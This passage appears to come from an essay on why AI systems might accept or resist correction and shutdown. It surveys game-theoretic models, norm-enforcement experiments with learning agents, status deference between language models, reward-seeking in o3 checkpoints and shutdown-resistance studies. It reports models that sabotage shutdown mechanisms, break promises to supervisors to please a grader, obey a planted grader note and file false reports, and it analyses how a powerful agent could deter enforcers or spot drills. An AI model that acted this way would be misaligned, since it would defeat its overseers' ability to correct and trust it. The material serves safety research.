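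Loyal supporters can also be unable to help. The immigrant male hyena's relatives, for example, are in another clan. An overseer would be in a similar position if the communication link to the people who would help was broken or controlled by the agent. An agent can also look for allies of its own, as Waffles did. People who depend on an AI system for their income might take its side, and so might other AI systems. Hyenas mostly support their kin, but this doesn't tell us whether copies of one model would support each other against an overseer. An overseer who counted on those copies for support would be assuming that they wouldn't.

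Above all, the supporters must be strong enough to win a fight. A hyena's supporters are about as strong as the animals they would have to fight, so two or three of them can usually overpower one opponent. A crowd of people may have no such advantage over an AI system that can copy itself or disable their tools. If the agent would lose 2 by yielding, and the overseer and every ally together could raise its loss from fighting only from 1 to 1.5, it would still do better to fight, even if it were certain that they would all come.

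## Agents that learn to obey because others punish them

Hyenas back particular individuals, but people also punish others for breaking a rule, even when the rule-breaker has not harmed them. If everybody around an AI system penalised it for ignoring a shutdown order, it might obey even though no single overseer could win a conflict with it. The dominant agents in Chicken Coop punished challengers only by defending their own claims.

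*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) calls a behaviour a norm when a community's customary pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. Norms can be useful or arbitrary. Recent work on norms in learning agents, such as *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026), still builds on two DeepMind projects from 2020 to 2022.

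### A poisonous berry and a pointless rule

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) put agents in a two-dimensional world with berries of 24 colours. Each population had 12 agents with separate neural networks, and eight of them played in each 1,000-step episode. An agent earned 4 points for each berry it ate. Pink berries were poisonous. Starting 100 steps after eating one, an agent earned only 1 point for each further berry.

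Agents could also fire a punishing beam. The agent that fired it lost 20 points, and the agent it hit lost 35. In some populations, certain berries were taboo. An agent that ate one was marked by a change of colour that only the other agents could see. Whoever then hit the marked agent received 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappeared.

The researchers trained five populations with no taboo, 15 with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and 15 with a taboo on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. They call the taboo on the harmless berry a "silly rule".

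Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. By the time the poison took effect, an agent had eaten many other berries, and nothing identified the pink one as the cause. Punishment came sooner and was easier to connect with the berry. Populations with a taboo learned to avoid the poison and eventually collected more total reward, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment.

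The silly rule raised earnings further for part of the training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods. In the fourth, fifth and sixth, populations with both taboos earned significantly more than those with only one, but the difference in the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

Late in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one, because of the order in which the agents learned. They soon stopped firing at unmarked agents, which only lost points for both sides. Then they got better at hitting marked ones. They learned to leave a taboo berry alone only once eating it reliably led to a penalty. A second taboo berry meant more marked agents early on, so the agents got more practice at punishing, and the skill is the same whichever berry the target has eaten.

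Differences between populations fit this account. Populations that punished more in the first fifth of training generally spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was −0.79 with one taboo and −0.39 with two, though the weaker correlation could be due to chance.

Skill at enforcing rules therefore carried over from one rule to another, but the agents had to learn to recognise and avoid each taboo berry separately. An AI system trained under many rules might become good at policing others without becoming more likely to obey a rule it had never been punished for breaking. In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) explain that they gave the agents no concept of a rule and no preference for following one. Compliance in the study meant only that an agent avoided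 whatever the group punished.

### If the punishers weakened or left

This compliance depends on how likely punishment is and how many points it takes away. An agent gains at most 4 points by eating the harmless taboo berry and loses 35 if it is hit for doing so. Breaking the rule therefore raises its expected score if the chance of being hit is below about 4/35, or 11%, a threshold that resembles the one for yielding in Chicken. If the agent became so robust that it lost only 3 points when hit, it could gain by breaking the rule even if punishment were certain.

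The punishers also need a reason to act. Suppose we added a rule to the original game that let a marked agent fire back and take 35 points from its punisher. Punishing earns 15 points, so an agent would gain from it on average only if the chance of retaliation were below 15/35, or about 43%. A powerful rule-breaker could therefore deter punishment by making each member of the group expect to lose points from punishing it, even if it couldn't defeat the whole group.

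Even without retaliation, the agents punished others only because the program rewarded them for it. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied this reward and did not show that punishment would evolve. Agents stopped firing the beam fastest in the populations with no taboo, where firing it always lost them points.

Köster and colleagues put each trained agent alone in a room with a single berry for up to 30 steps, with learning switched off. Agents that had trained under a taboo still tended to avoid the taboo berry, so the habit did not depend on having a punisher in view. The researchers did not remove the punishers and let the agents keep learning, nor did they make the punishers weaker.

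This is a weak kind of persistence, because the policy was frozen. If learning resumed with no punishers around, an agent that ate the harmless taboo berry would gain 4 points without penalty. The habit of avoiding it would probably fade, slowly at first because the agent would seldom try the berry. The same would probably happen with the poisonous berry, although avoiding it is in the agent's own interest. The populations without taboos never discovered that it was poisonous, and punishment taught the others to avoid it without teaching them the reason. By analogy, an agent that accepted correction only to escape a penalty might stop accepting it once the penalty was gone, even where correction was good for it.

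### Learning what the group disapproves of

The taboos in the berry world were built in, but in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), groups of agents could develop their own. Each agent could see every sanction in its group, as if all drivers shared a database of who had honked at whom and why.

Each agent had a second neural network, a classifier, which learned from these records to predict whether the group would punish what the agent was looking at. The agent then received an extra reward, depending on what it did:

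- If it punished another agent and the classifier put the probability of punishment at 50% or more, it gained α.
- If it punished another agent and the classifier put the probability below 50%, it lost β.
- If it did not punish, it received nothing extra.

In the main experiments, β was twice α, so agents tended to join in whatever punishing was already common, and patterns that had started by chance grew stronger.

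In one game, 16 agents planted and ate berries of three colours. A colour grew faster the more of it there was, so the group did best by concentrating on one. But half the agents preferred red and half preferred green, and each agent did better by eating while others planted. In another game, the group had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, and enough agents had to do the work. Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game ten times. In both games, agents with the classifier and its reward coordinated better and earned more on average than agents that used the same basic learning algorithm without these additions.

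The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from how the agents used punishment. Some groups still settled on a bad norm and grew blue berries, which no agent preferred.

The extra reward gives agents a lasting motive to enforce norms by punishing as the group does, but they get none of it for complying. They comply to avoid being hit. One hit freezes an agent for 25 steps, and another soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes it from the game for 25 more. A different design could reward compliance directly, somewhat as pride and shame do in people. Vinitsky and colleagues did not test whether their agents went on complying after punishment stopped or weakened.

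Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, more clearly separate learning a group's rules from being motivated to follow them. Their agents infer the rules by watching experienced members, without any sanctions, and can sustain the rules as members join and leave. But the experiments don't address why agents would want to follow the rules.

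### With and without punishment

*Avalon-M1* (2026) provides the nearest thing to a direct comparison of behaviour with and without punishment. It tracks how a model's behaviour changed during reinforcement learning on collective rewards. In a public goods game, each player decides how much of its money to put into a pot that benefits everyone. When the game included a punishment stage, the model contributed 94–97% of its money throughout training. Without that stage, its contributions peaked at 81% at training step 100, fell to 31% by step 150 and then only partly recovered.

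A model at the same point in training could therefore be very generous in the version of the game with punishment and fairly selfish in the version without it. Anyone who watched only the version with punishment would have seen almost no change. The comparison does not show how long compliance lasts after punishment ends, because it compares two versions of the game instead of removing punishment partway through. No published experiment appears to have removed punishment partway through for learning agents and then tracked their compliance.

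The same project included a scenario closer to shutdown, in which a crew was short of air and some agents had to leave. Agents picked by the crew's own lottery complied 61% of the time early on, 77% at the peak and 68% at step 200. The games differ too much for a strict comparison, but agents complied much less often than one might have expected from the punishment game.

Evidence about weakened punishers is scarcer and comes from evolutionary models. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), cooperation in a population fell appreciably when an institution penalised the members who punish defectors as well as the defectors themselves. The punishers were also cooperators, so penalising them removed both cooperation and the means of enforcing it. These populations evolve by fixed rules, so the result only suggests what might happen among agents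 that learn.

Punishers can also become lax even if nobody weakens them. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), simulated people run by a language model punished a selfish act 64.8% of the time when others could see them punish, and 48.9% when nobody could. *Internal vs. External* (2026) had agents discuss and write rules for their own societies. In 30 runs, they never proposed that members punish each other at their own expense, and left penalties to an administrator. An overseer who wanted AI agents to police one another would probably have to keep rewarding them for it.

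The overseer would also have to make sure that the agents that enforce the rules are honest. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report rule-breakers and found that misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of their competitors.

### Rules in new places

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether agents could obey a learned rule in situations where nobody had punished them before. An agent joins a simulated community, such as a café, that has a hidden, arbitrary rule about something like which door to use. For 200 steps, it sees a red cross appear on anyone who breaks the rule. It then has to complete a task without breaking the rule, either in the same layout with people in new positions or in a different layout.

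Reinforcement learning agents did badly when Li and colleagues trained one from scratch for each rule, for a million steps, using two types of network. The better type completed its task without a violation in 12.7% of episodes in the layout it had trained on, and in 2.0% in other layouts. On rules that only restrict where an agent may go, its success rate fell from 44.4% in the training layout to 8.3% in others. The other type completed every task when there were no penalties for violations or collisions, but only 10.7% of its goals with penalties, possibly because they taught it to avoid acting at all.

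The three strongest language models did much better, and most of what they learned carried over to new layouts. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, succeeded in 55.3% of episodes in the familiar layout and 51.3% in new ones. Four smaller models did even worse than the reinforcement learning agents in the familiar layout, succeeding in at most 3.3% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. This matters for correctability because an overseer can tell a language model to shut down on request instead of leaving it to guess the rule from punishments. These tests do not address whether the model would follow the rule when it had much to lose.

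The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol continued to infer a rule that did not exist while other agents broke it 173 times without punishment, and revised that inference only after it was penalized itself.

### Why shutdown is a hard case

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Is social policing of unusual norm violations hard to learn?* (2026), argues that people are badly prepared to respond to unusual violations. They learn norms mostly by seeing what happens in particular cases, so they learn a lot about common violations and little about rare ones. For instance, people usually punish a liar by telling others about the lie. That does not work on somebody who lies blatantly in public, and it is unclear who should do what instead. Inventing a new punishment is socially risky and doing nothing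 is easy to excuse, so a little uncertainty may be enough to keep everyone from acting.

The post is tentative and concerns human society, so it applies to AI only by analogy. But shutting down a powerful system against its resistance would be such a case. The staff might have practised pausing it for maintenance many times without ever facing a refusal. They might not know whether a delay counted as a refusal, who had the authority to cut the power, or whether anyone would back them if they cut it and turned out to be wrong.

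Vinitsky and colleagues saw something similar in their own agents. In the main experiments, they stopped the classifier from learning after a fixed period. When they let it keep learning in the cleaning game, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. One explanation they suggest, but could not confirm, is that once punishment had suppressed a behaviour, the classifier no longer received examples of it and lost what it had learned about the group's disapproval, so the behaviour could return. Another possibility is that the classifier learned from stray hits on cooperative agents and began to recommend punishing cooperation.

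If forgetting was the cause, successful enforcement can undermine itself. Freezing the classifier avoids this but also stops it from learning about new offences.

The agent, like its enforcers, lacks practice. Agents in the berry world trained for about a billion steps, or a million episodes, with taboo berries around them throughout. An AI system may face a real shutdown order only a few times, and only once after it has become powerful enough to resist. If it learns mainly from its own violations, as the models in NormGym did, it would learn most from refusing to shut down and being punished for it. Its overseers can't safely arrange that with a system that might resist successfully.

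Shutdown drills could provide some of the missing practice. The silly rule suggests that enforcing even pointless stops would make the enforcers more skilled, and the agent would get used to stopping. But it would get used to stopping only when it had little to lose, and it might behave differently if it could tell a drill from a real shutdown.

The agent would also learn from frequent drills how well enforcement was working. Köster and colleagues describe a 2019 simulation by Hadfield-Menell and others in which silly rules that took little effort to follow helped groups stay together after members had lost some confidence in enforcement, because members had more chances to see whether the group still punished violations. An AI system could use the same information to detect when its overseers could no longer enforce anything.

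## Language models that yield to rank, ability or a grader

A language model may give way simply because someone has told it that it is the junior partner, even if nobody has ever punished it for refusing. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested this by adapting a 1972 sociology experiment. In the original, Joseph Berger and others asked pairs of enlisted Air Force personnel to judge whether sets of rectangles contained more black or more white. Those who believed their partner was an officer gave up their own answers more readily, although military rank has nothing to do with judging rectangles.

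### Film reviews and job titles

Barkett gave two language models the same film review, and each rated how positive it was on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model read a description of its partner, saw both ratings, and could then keep or revise its own. In the last prompt, Barkett stressed accuracy and added that considering a partner's judgement was legitimate and valuable.

A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating toward its partner's by more than 0.01. If the partner had answered 0.90, moving from 0.70 to 0.72 counted the same as moving all the way to 0.90. Both models could also defer in the same trial by moving toward each other, so a high rate of deference does not by itself mean that one model ranked above the other.

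Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. In the others, GPT-4.1-nano worked with a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Barkett treats as the weaker model. The prompts either made one partner a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", gave both equal status, or left status out. The methods section gives 50 trials per condition, but the results cover about 500. Every trial used fresh copies of the models and a new review, so no pair had worked together before.

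| First model | Second model | First deferred | Second deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, senior | GPT-4.1-nano, junior | 24% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, equal | GPT-4.1-nano, equal | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, senior | GPT-3.5, junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, equal | GPT-3.5, equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, no status | GPT-3.5, no status | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, junior | GPT-3.5, senior | 77% | 74% |

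The clearest evidence that rank matters comes from the identical models. The same network deferred more than twice as often when it was the junior as when it was the senior, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

### Did ability outweigh rank?

Barkett concludes that differences in ability outweigh differences in status in their effect on deference. GPT-4.1-nano deferred to an equal-status copy of itself in 44% of trials. Making it the junior raised that rate by 15 percentage points, to 59%. GPT-3.5 deferred to an equal-status GPT-4.1-nano in 78% of trials, 34 points above the same baseline.

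The stronger model's results don't fit this conclusion. GPT-4.1-nano also deferred 33 points more often when its equal-status partner was GPT-3.5 instead of another GPT-4.1-nano. If models defer to ability, it should have deferred less to a weaker partner. In mixed pairs, the two models deferred about equally often unless GPT-4.1-nano was the senior. Labeling it the senior, with no other change, cut its deference rate by 39 points, which is a larger change than the one Barkett attributes to ability.

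It is also hard to see how the models could have detected which of them was more able. Barkett suggests that they sense this implicitly, so that GPT-3.5 treats disagreement with a better model as a sign of its own error. But the printed prompts never name the partner's model. Where they describe the partner, they give its gender, education, experience, achievements, institution and expertise. Otherwise, the only information a model received about its partner was a single number, such as 0.8, and it was never paired with the same partner twice.

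The experiment also did not establish that GPT-4.1-nano was better at the task. Barkett supports the ranking by citing how much text each model can handle, about a million tokens (word fragments) for GPT-4.1-nano and 16,000 for GPT-3.5, but a film review fits easily within either limit. The reviews were labelled positive or negative, so Barkett could have checked which model rated them more accurately, but the thesis reports no such check.

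A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 revises its ratings readily, whatever its rank. It deferred in 74% to 78% of trials in all four of its conditions, even when it was the senior. Rank does affect GPT-4.1-nano, at least when it is the senior. These two tendencies would explain the results from the mixed pairs without any difference in ability.

This still leaves GPT-4.1-nano's own increase from 43% to 76%, part of which may come from how the experiment counted deference. When two models give a review the same rating, neither can move toward the other. Copies of one model probably tie more often than different models do, and judging by the number of trials, Barkett seems to have kept ties in the total. The thesis does not report how many ties there were.

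Suppose, for illustration, that identical models agreed in a quarter of trials and different models never did. In the trials where identical models disagreed, the junior would have deferred 79% of the time and the senior 32%, close to the 78% and 37% in mixed pairs. Identical models of equal status would have deferred 57% to 59% of the time, so the 33-point gap between identical and mixed pairs would shrink to 19. Different models probably also disagree by larger amounts, which would give both more reason to reconsider.

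The study lacks a comparison in which two GPT-3.5s are paired with each other. If they also deferred in about 77% of trials, the weaker model's high rate would have nothing to do with its partner's ability. If they deferred much less, Barkett's case would be stronger, though the stronger model's behaviour would still need explaining.

### Rank as an instruction

An earlier pilot helps explain why the junior deferred. There, Barkett described only credentials and expertise, much as in studies of people, and the two partners' rates of deference differed by 6 points, which could easily be chance. The difference rose to 35 points after Barkett used the prompts to assign explicit roles and say whose judgement took precedence. Barkett concludes that the models respond mainly to instructions about how to weigh each other's answers, and much less to signs of social standing.

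That seems right, and it makes this deference different from a hen's or a Chicken Coop agent's. The junior model had not lost to the senior or learned that the senior would press its claim. It mostly did as the prompt instructed, but "senior expert" implies knowledge as well as rank, so the model may also have deferred to its partner's supposed expertise.

Deference of this kind lasts as long as the instruction does, provided the model keeps following instructions, so it need not end when the junior becomes more powerful. But anyone who can edit the prompt can change how much the model defers. In the mixed pairs, Barkett roughly halved GPT-4.1-nano's deference by making it the senior instead of the junior. A powerful agent might be able to do the same, for example if it writes the instructions for its own copies.

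The senior label could also make a model harder to correct. A company might tell its most capable model that it leads a project, meaning only that it should coordinate the work. If the model generalised as GPT-4.1-nano did, it would become less willing to revise its judgements when somebody disagreed, even if that person was responsible for correcting it.

Revising a rating is very different from accepting shutdown, however. It did not prevent the model from finishing its task, and the rating had no consequences after the trial, so the model lost almost nothing by deferring. Both models were also small and old by December 2026, and the larger models that people now use as agents may treat rank differently.

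### Siding with the grader

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, where an automated grader scores each attempt, often by running tests on the code. A model might learn from this to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader will reward and do that. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

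*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The team, from OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research, studied checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

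They had to change that belief without changing anything else. A line in the prompt would not have been enough, because the claims were false and often odd, and the model might not have believed them or might have realised that it was being tested. When they did put such a conflict in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

They therefore trained the models on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as if the claim were true. They trained each model on about 4,600 documents about what the grader rewards and a similar number about what one other authority wants or requires. That authority was the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European Union law. None of the documents described AI models acting on these preferences, because a model trained on such descriptions might simply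 have copied the behaviour.

The preferences had to conflict, because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain coding style may adopt it to please its users, assuming they like it too. In early trials, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a style, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

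So the researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred feature f and the other authority preferred its opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is

(rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

A positive number means the model sides with the grader, and a negative one means it sides with the other authority. For example, if a model used single quotation marks 70% of the time when the grader preferred them and 40% of the time when the grader preferred double ones, the gap would be 30 points. The researchers began with matters of taste like this one so that neither answer was better.

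Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership and the invented law as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The average gap changed comparatively little when two of the other authorities conflicted. So the later checkpoints had become more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than more obedient in general.

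### Breaking a promise

Højmark and colleagues then tested more serious behavior than the use of quotation marks. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not complete its coding task without that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse.

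| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points at the early checkpoint to 78 at the late one. Differences in percentage points understate changes near 0 or 100, so the researchers use odds for their main coding results. Learning that the grader rewards completion instead of honesty roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68.

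In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader would reward. A model that followed its developers would have kept its promise when they wanted honesty and broken it when they wanted the task done. The late checkpoint mostly did the reverse. Even in the 91% of cases where it kept its promise, its honesty went against what it had learned about its developers' wishes.

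The late checkpoint, however, broke its promise about as often after reading that the grader rewards completion as it had before reading any of the documents, so nearly all the change came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. It may already have expected graders to reward completion. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the models more honest overall.

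The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes the same pattern in a second test, where the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

The method also gave the right answer in cases where the researchers knew it in advance. They trained one version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests, sided with the grader by 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similarly trained Kimi K2.5 shifted much less towards the grader, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned cheating less thoroughly.

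A model can seek reward without cheating, though. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that sees how to make its code pass the tests by cheating, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and does the work properly. Meinke says this model behaves as intended but not really for the right reasons. An overseer who looked only for cheating would find nothing wrong with it.

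Reading the model's reasoning would not settle the matter either. In tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that an internal monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

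### Will more training make it worse?

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in almost any training environment. But the o3 results show this trend in only one training run, so it may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

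The amount and variety of training might explain the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar hypothesis based on a toy model, in which sufficiently diverse training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

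For example, suppose a model trains for 10,000 episodes, spread evenly over ten environments. A habit that works in only one environment can earn reward in at most 1,000 episodes. With 1,000 environments, that falls to ten. Asking what the grader wants could earn reward in all 10,000 episodes in both cases, so training would favor the narrow habits only if asking this were rare enough at the start or unreliable enough.

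This prediction complicates any attempt to teach deference through practice. Running shutdown drills in many different settings is the obvious way to make a model accept shutdown everywhere, but a model could do well in all of them by learning to stop whenever it thinks a grader is rewarding it for stopping. The variety meant to make its deference general could instead make it depend on the grader. A model motivated to accept correction would also do well in every drill, so we can't tell from the prediction which motive the model would learn. That may depend on which motive was more common before the drills began, and on how often the grader made mistakes that only a reward-seeker would exploit.

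### A person, or whoever controls the reward

These results might still somewhat reassure an overseer. Companies build the graders, so a model that defers to the grader would indirectly be deferring to its developers.

But the models don't seem to think of the grader as a person. Schoen, one of the paper's authors, agrees with another commenter that the grader is not an actual human who approves or disapproves, and adds that it doesn't seem to be some other human authority either. In coding environments, models search for a literal grader. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data next to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

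Whoever wrote that block of data had no authority over the model, and the user's request was reasonable. This is the same weakness as deferring to a number in Chicken Coop. A reward-seeking model would obey an intruder who had taken over the grader, or who had only convinced the model that they had, and it might ignore the rightful overseer.

How a model behaves when power shifts depends on why it wants the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. Their measure cannot separate the two, because both kinds of model do what they think the grader rewards while somebody is grading them.

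A model that pleases graders to protect another goal has no reason to continue once they can no longer affect that goal. Its deference is like the stag's, except that it expects to lose its goal or its influence rather than a fight. If it then stopped deferring, that would be the treacherous turn described in the first section, produced by ordinary training on coding tasks.

A model that values approval for its own sake might keep deferring after it became more powerful, since power would not make approval less attractive. But it could also use that power to take control of the grading process and give itself the highest score, and it would then have a reason to resist an overseer who tried to restore the old grader. If nobody was grading it, its past behaviour would give little indication of what it would do.

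The o3 checkpoints are limited evidence because OpenAI took them from a run without safety training, so they are not what its customers used. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, mostly coding, and say they cannot rule out that some difference between the sets of documents favoured one authority. Still, this is one of the few experiments that make a model choose between the party that controls reward and the people entitled to direct it, and the late checkpoint mostly chose the party that controls reward.

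### Whether language models accept shutdown

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested shutdown directly by giving models a simple task in a computer environment that included a shutdown mechanism. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the mechanism to finish the task, even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. In some cases, the rate of interference reached 97%.

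How often models accepted shutdown depended heavily on how clearly the prompt told them to allow it and how strongly it suggested that their own survival was at stake. They were also less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where operators normally put standing orders, than when it appeared in the user's message. Deference to rank would produce the opposite result, because developers generally train models to give the system prompt priority.

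Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), arguing that the instructions left it unclear whether finishing the task or allowing shutdown came first. When the researchers stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting.

That is good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in those models, since one clear sentence should not be enough to remove such a drive. But an overseer in an emergency may not have written that sentence in advance. The models also had nothing to gain from refusing except finishing a simple task, and none had become more powerful since training. All date from 2025, and later models may behave differently.

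Reward-seeking could also explain part of the resistance to shutdown, because training usually rewards finishing a task and gives nothing for stopping halfway. No published experiment appears to have tested this, although a method exists. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that graders reward accepting shutdown while its developers want the task finished, train another copy to believe the reverse, and compare how often each one stops. Without such a test, researchers cannot tell whether a newer model that accepts every shutdown in an evaluation is correctable or has recognised the evaluation and concluded that graders reward acceptance.

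## Deferring out of uncertainty or by design

An agent might also accept correction because it thinks its overseer knows something it doesn't, as a ship's captain follows a harbour pilot. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this would lead a robot to leave its off switch enabled.

### The off-switch game

The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims only to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how good the action would be. The human knows how good it would be, but cannot simply write this down for the robot.

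Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −8. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average. If the robot waits and the human never makes mistakes, the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a faultless human, waiting is never worse than the other options and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the human.

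The human's choice matters to the robot because it carries information. If the switch turned the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1.4, and the robot would do better to act.

In the game, the robot can disable its off switch from the start without penalty, and it still waits. Becoming more powerful would therefore give it no new reason to resist, though becoming more knowledgeable could.

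### When the human makes mistakes

If the human chooses wrongly at a rate of e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 8 = 6 − 9.2e

This is more than 2.8 only while e is below 35%. As the robot becomes surer that the action is good, it tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
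|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6 | 35% of the time |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.08% |

A robot that defers because it is uncertain defers less as it learns more, much as an agent in Chicken submits less as it gets stronger. A more capable robot may also make plans that are harder for the human to judge, so the human's error rate could rise while the robot tolerates fewer errors.

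In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. That seems right for a toddler, but a system far more capable than its overseers might judge them to be about as reliable as the toddler.

Higher stakes strengthen deference here, the opposite of their effect in Chicken. If the bad outcome were worth −100 instead of −8, a robot that was 95% confident would wait for a human who erred up to 34% of the time. This deference can therefore be strong where a mistake would be disastrous, as long as the robot recognises that its action might be the mistake.

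Whether the robot defers also depends on which kind of error the human makes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for a human who errs at different rates on good and bad actions. Waiting is better than acting when, on average, the human would prevent more harm than the benefit they would block. For the robot that is 60% confident, an overseer who misses half the bad actions and blocks 5% of the good ones prevents 1.6 of harm and blocks 0.3 of benefit, so the robot waits. An overseer who catches every bad action but blocks 60% of the good ones prevents 3.2 and blocks 3.6, so the robot acts. An overseer who presses the button too readily can therefore lose this kind of deference sooner than a lax one.

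Designers could make the robot less sure of itself than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### More rounds and other ways to learn

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines a longer version of the game. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which an AI learns a human's goals by interacting with that human.) Suppose there are 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes one in the first round, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that this action is bad, but the other might be good and 99 rounds remain. It does better to stay on and ask about the other action.

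The post repairs this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ordering a shutdown. A shutdown order then means that none of the robot's actions is worth taking. But asking takes the human's time. Consulting even a faultless human would gain the robot that is 95% confident only 0.4, so if each question subtracted 0.5 from the payoff, the robot would act without asking. The post adds that agents that disobey in these games typically pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the action the human has just rejected.

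In the original off-switch game, the robot can learn about the human's goals only by waiting for the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies AI risk, has made a related objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned everything it can from people, uncertainty gives it no further reason to defer to them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this objection as MIRI's response to the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, who co-invented the game.

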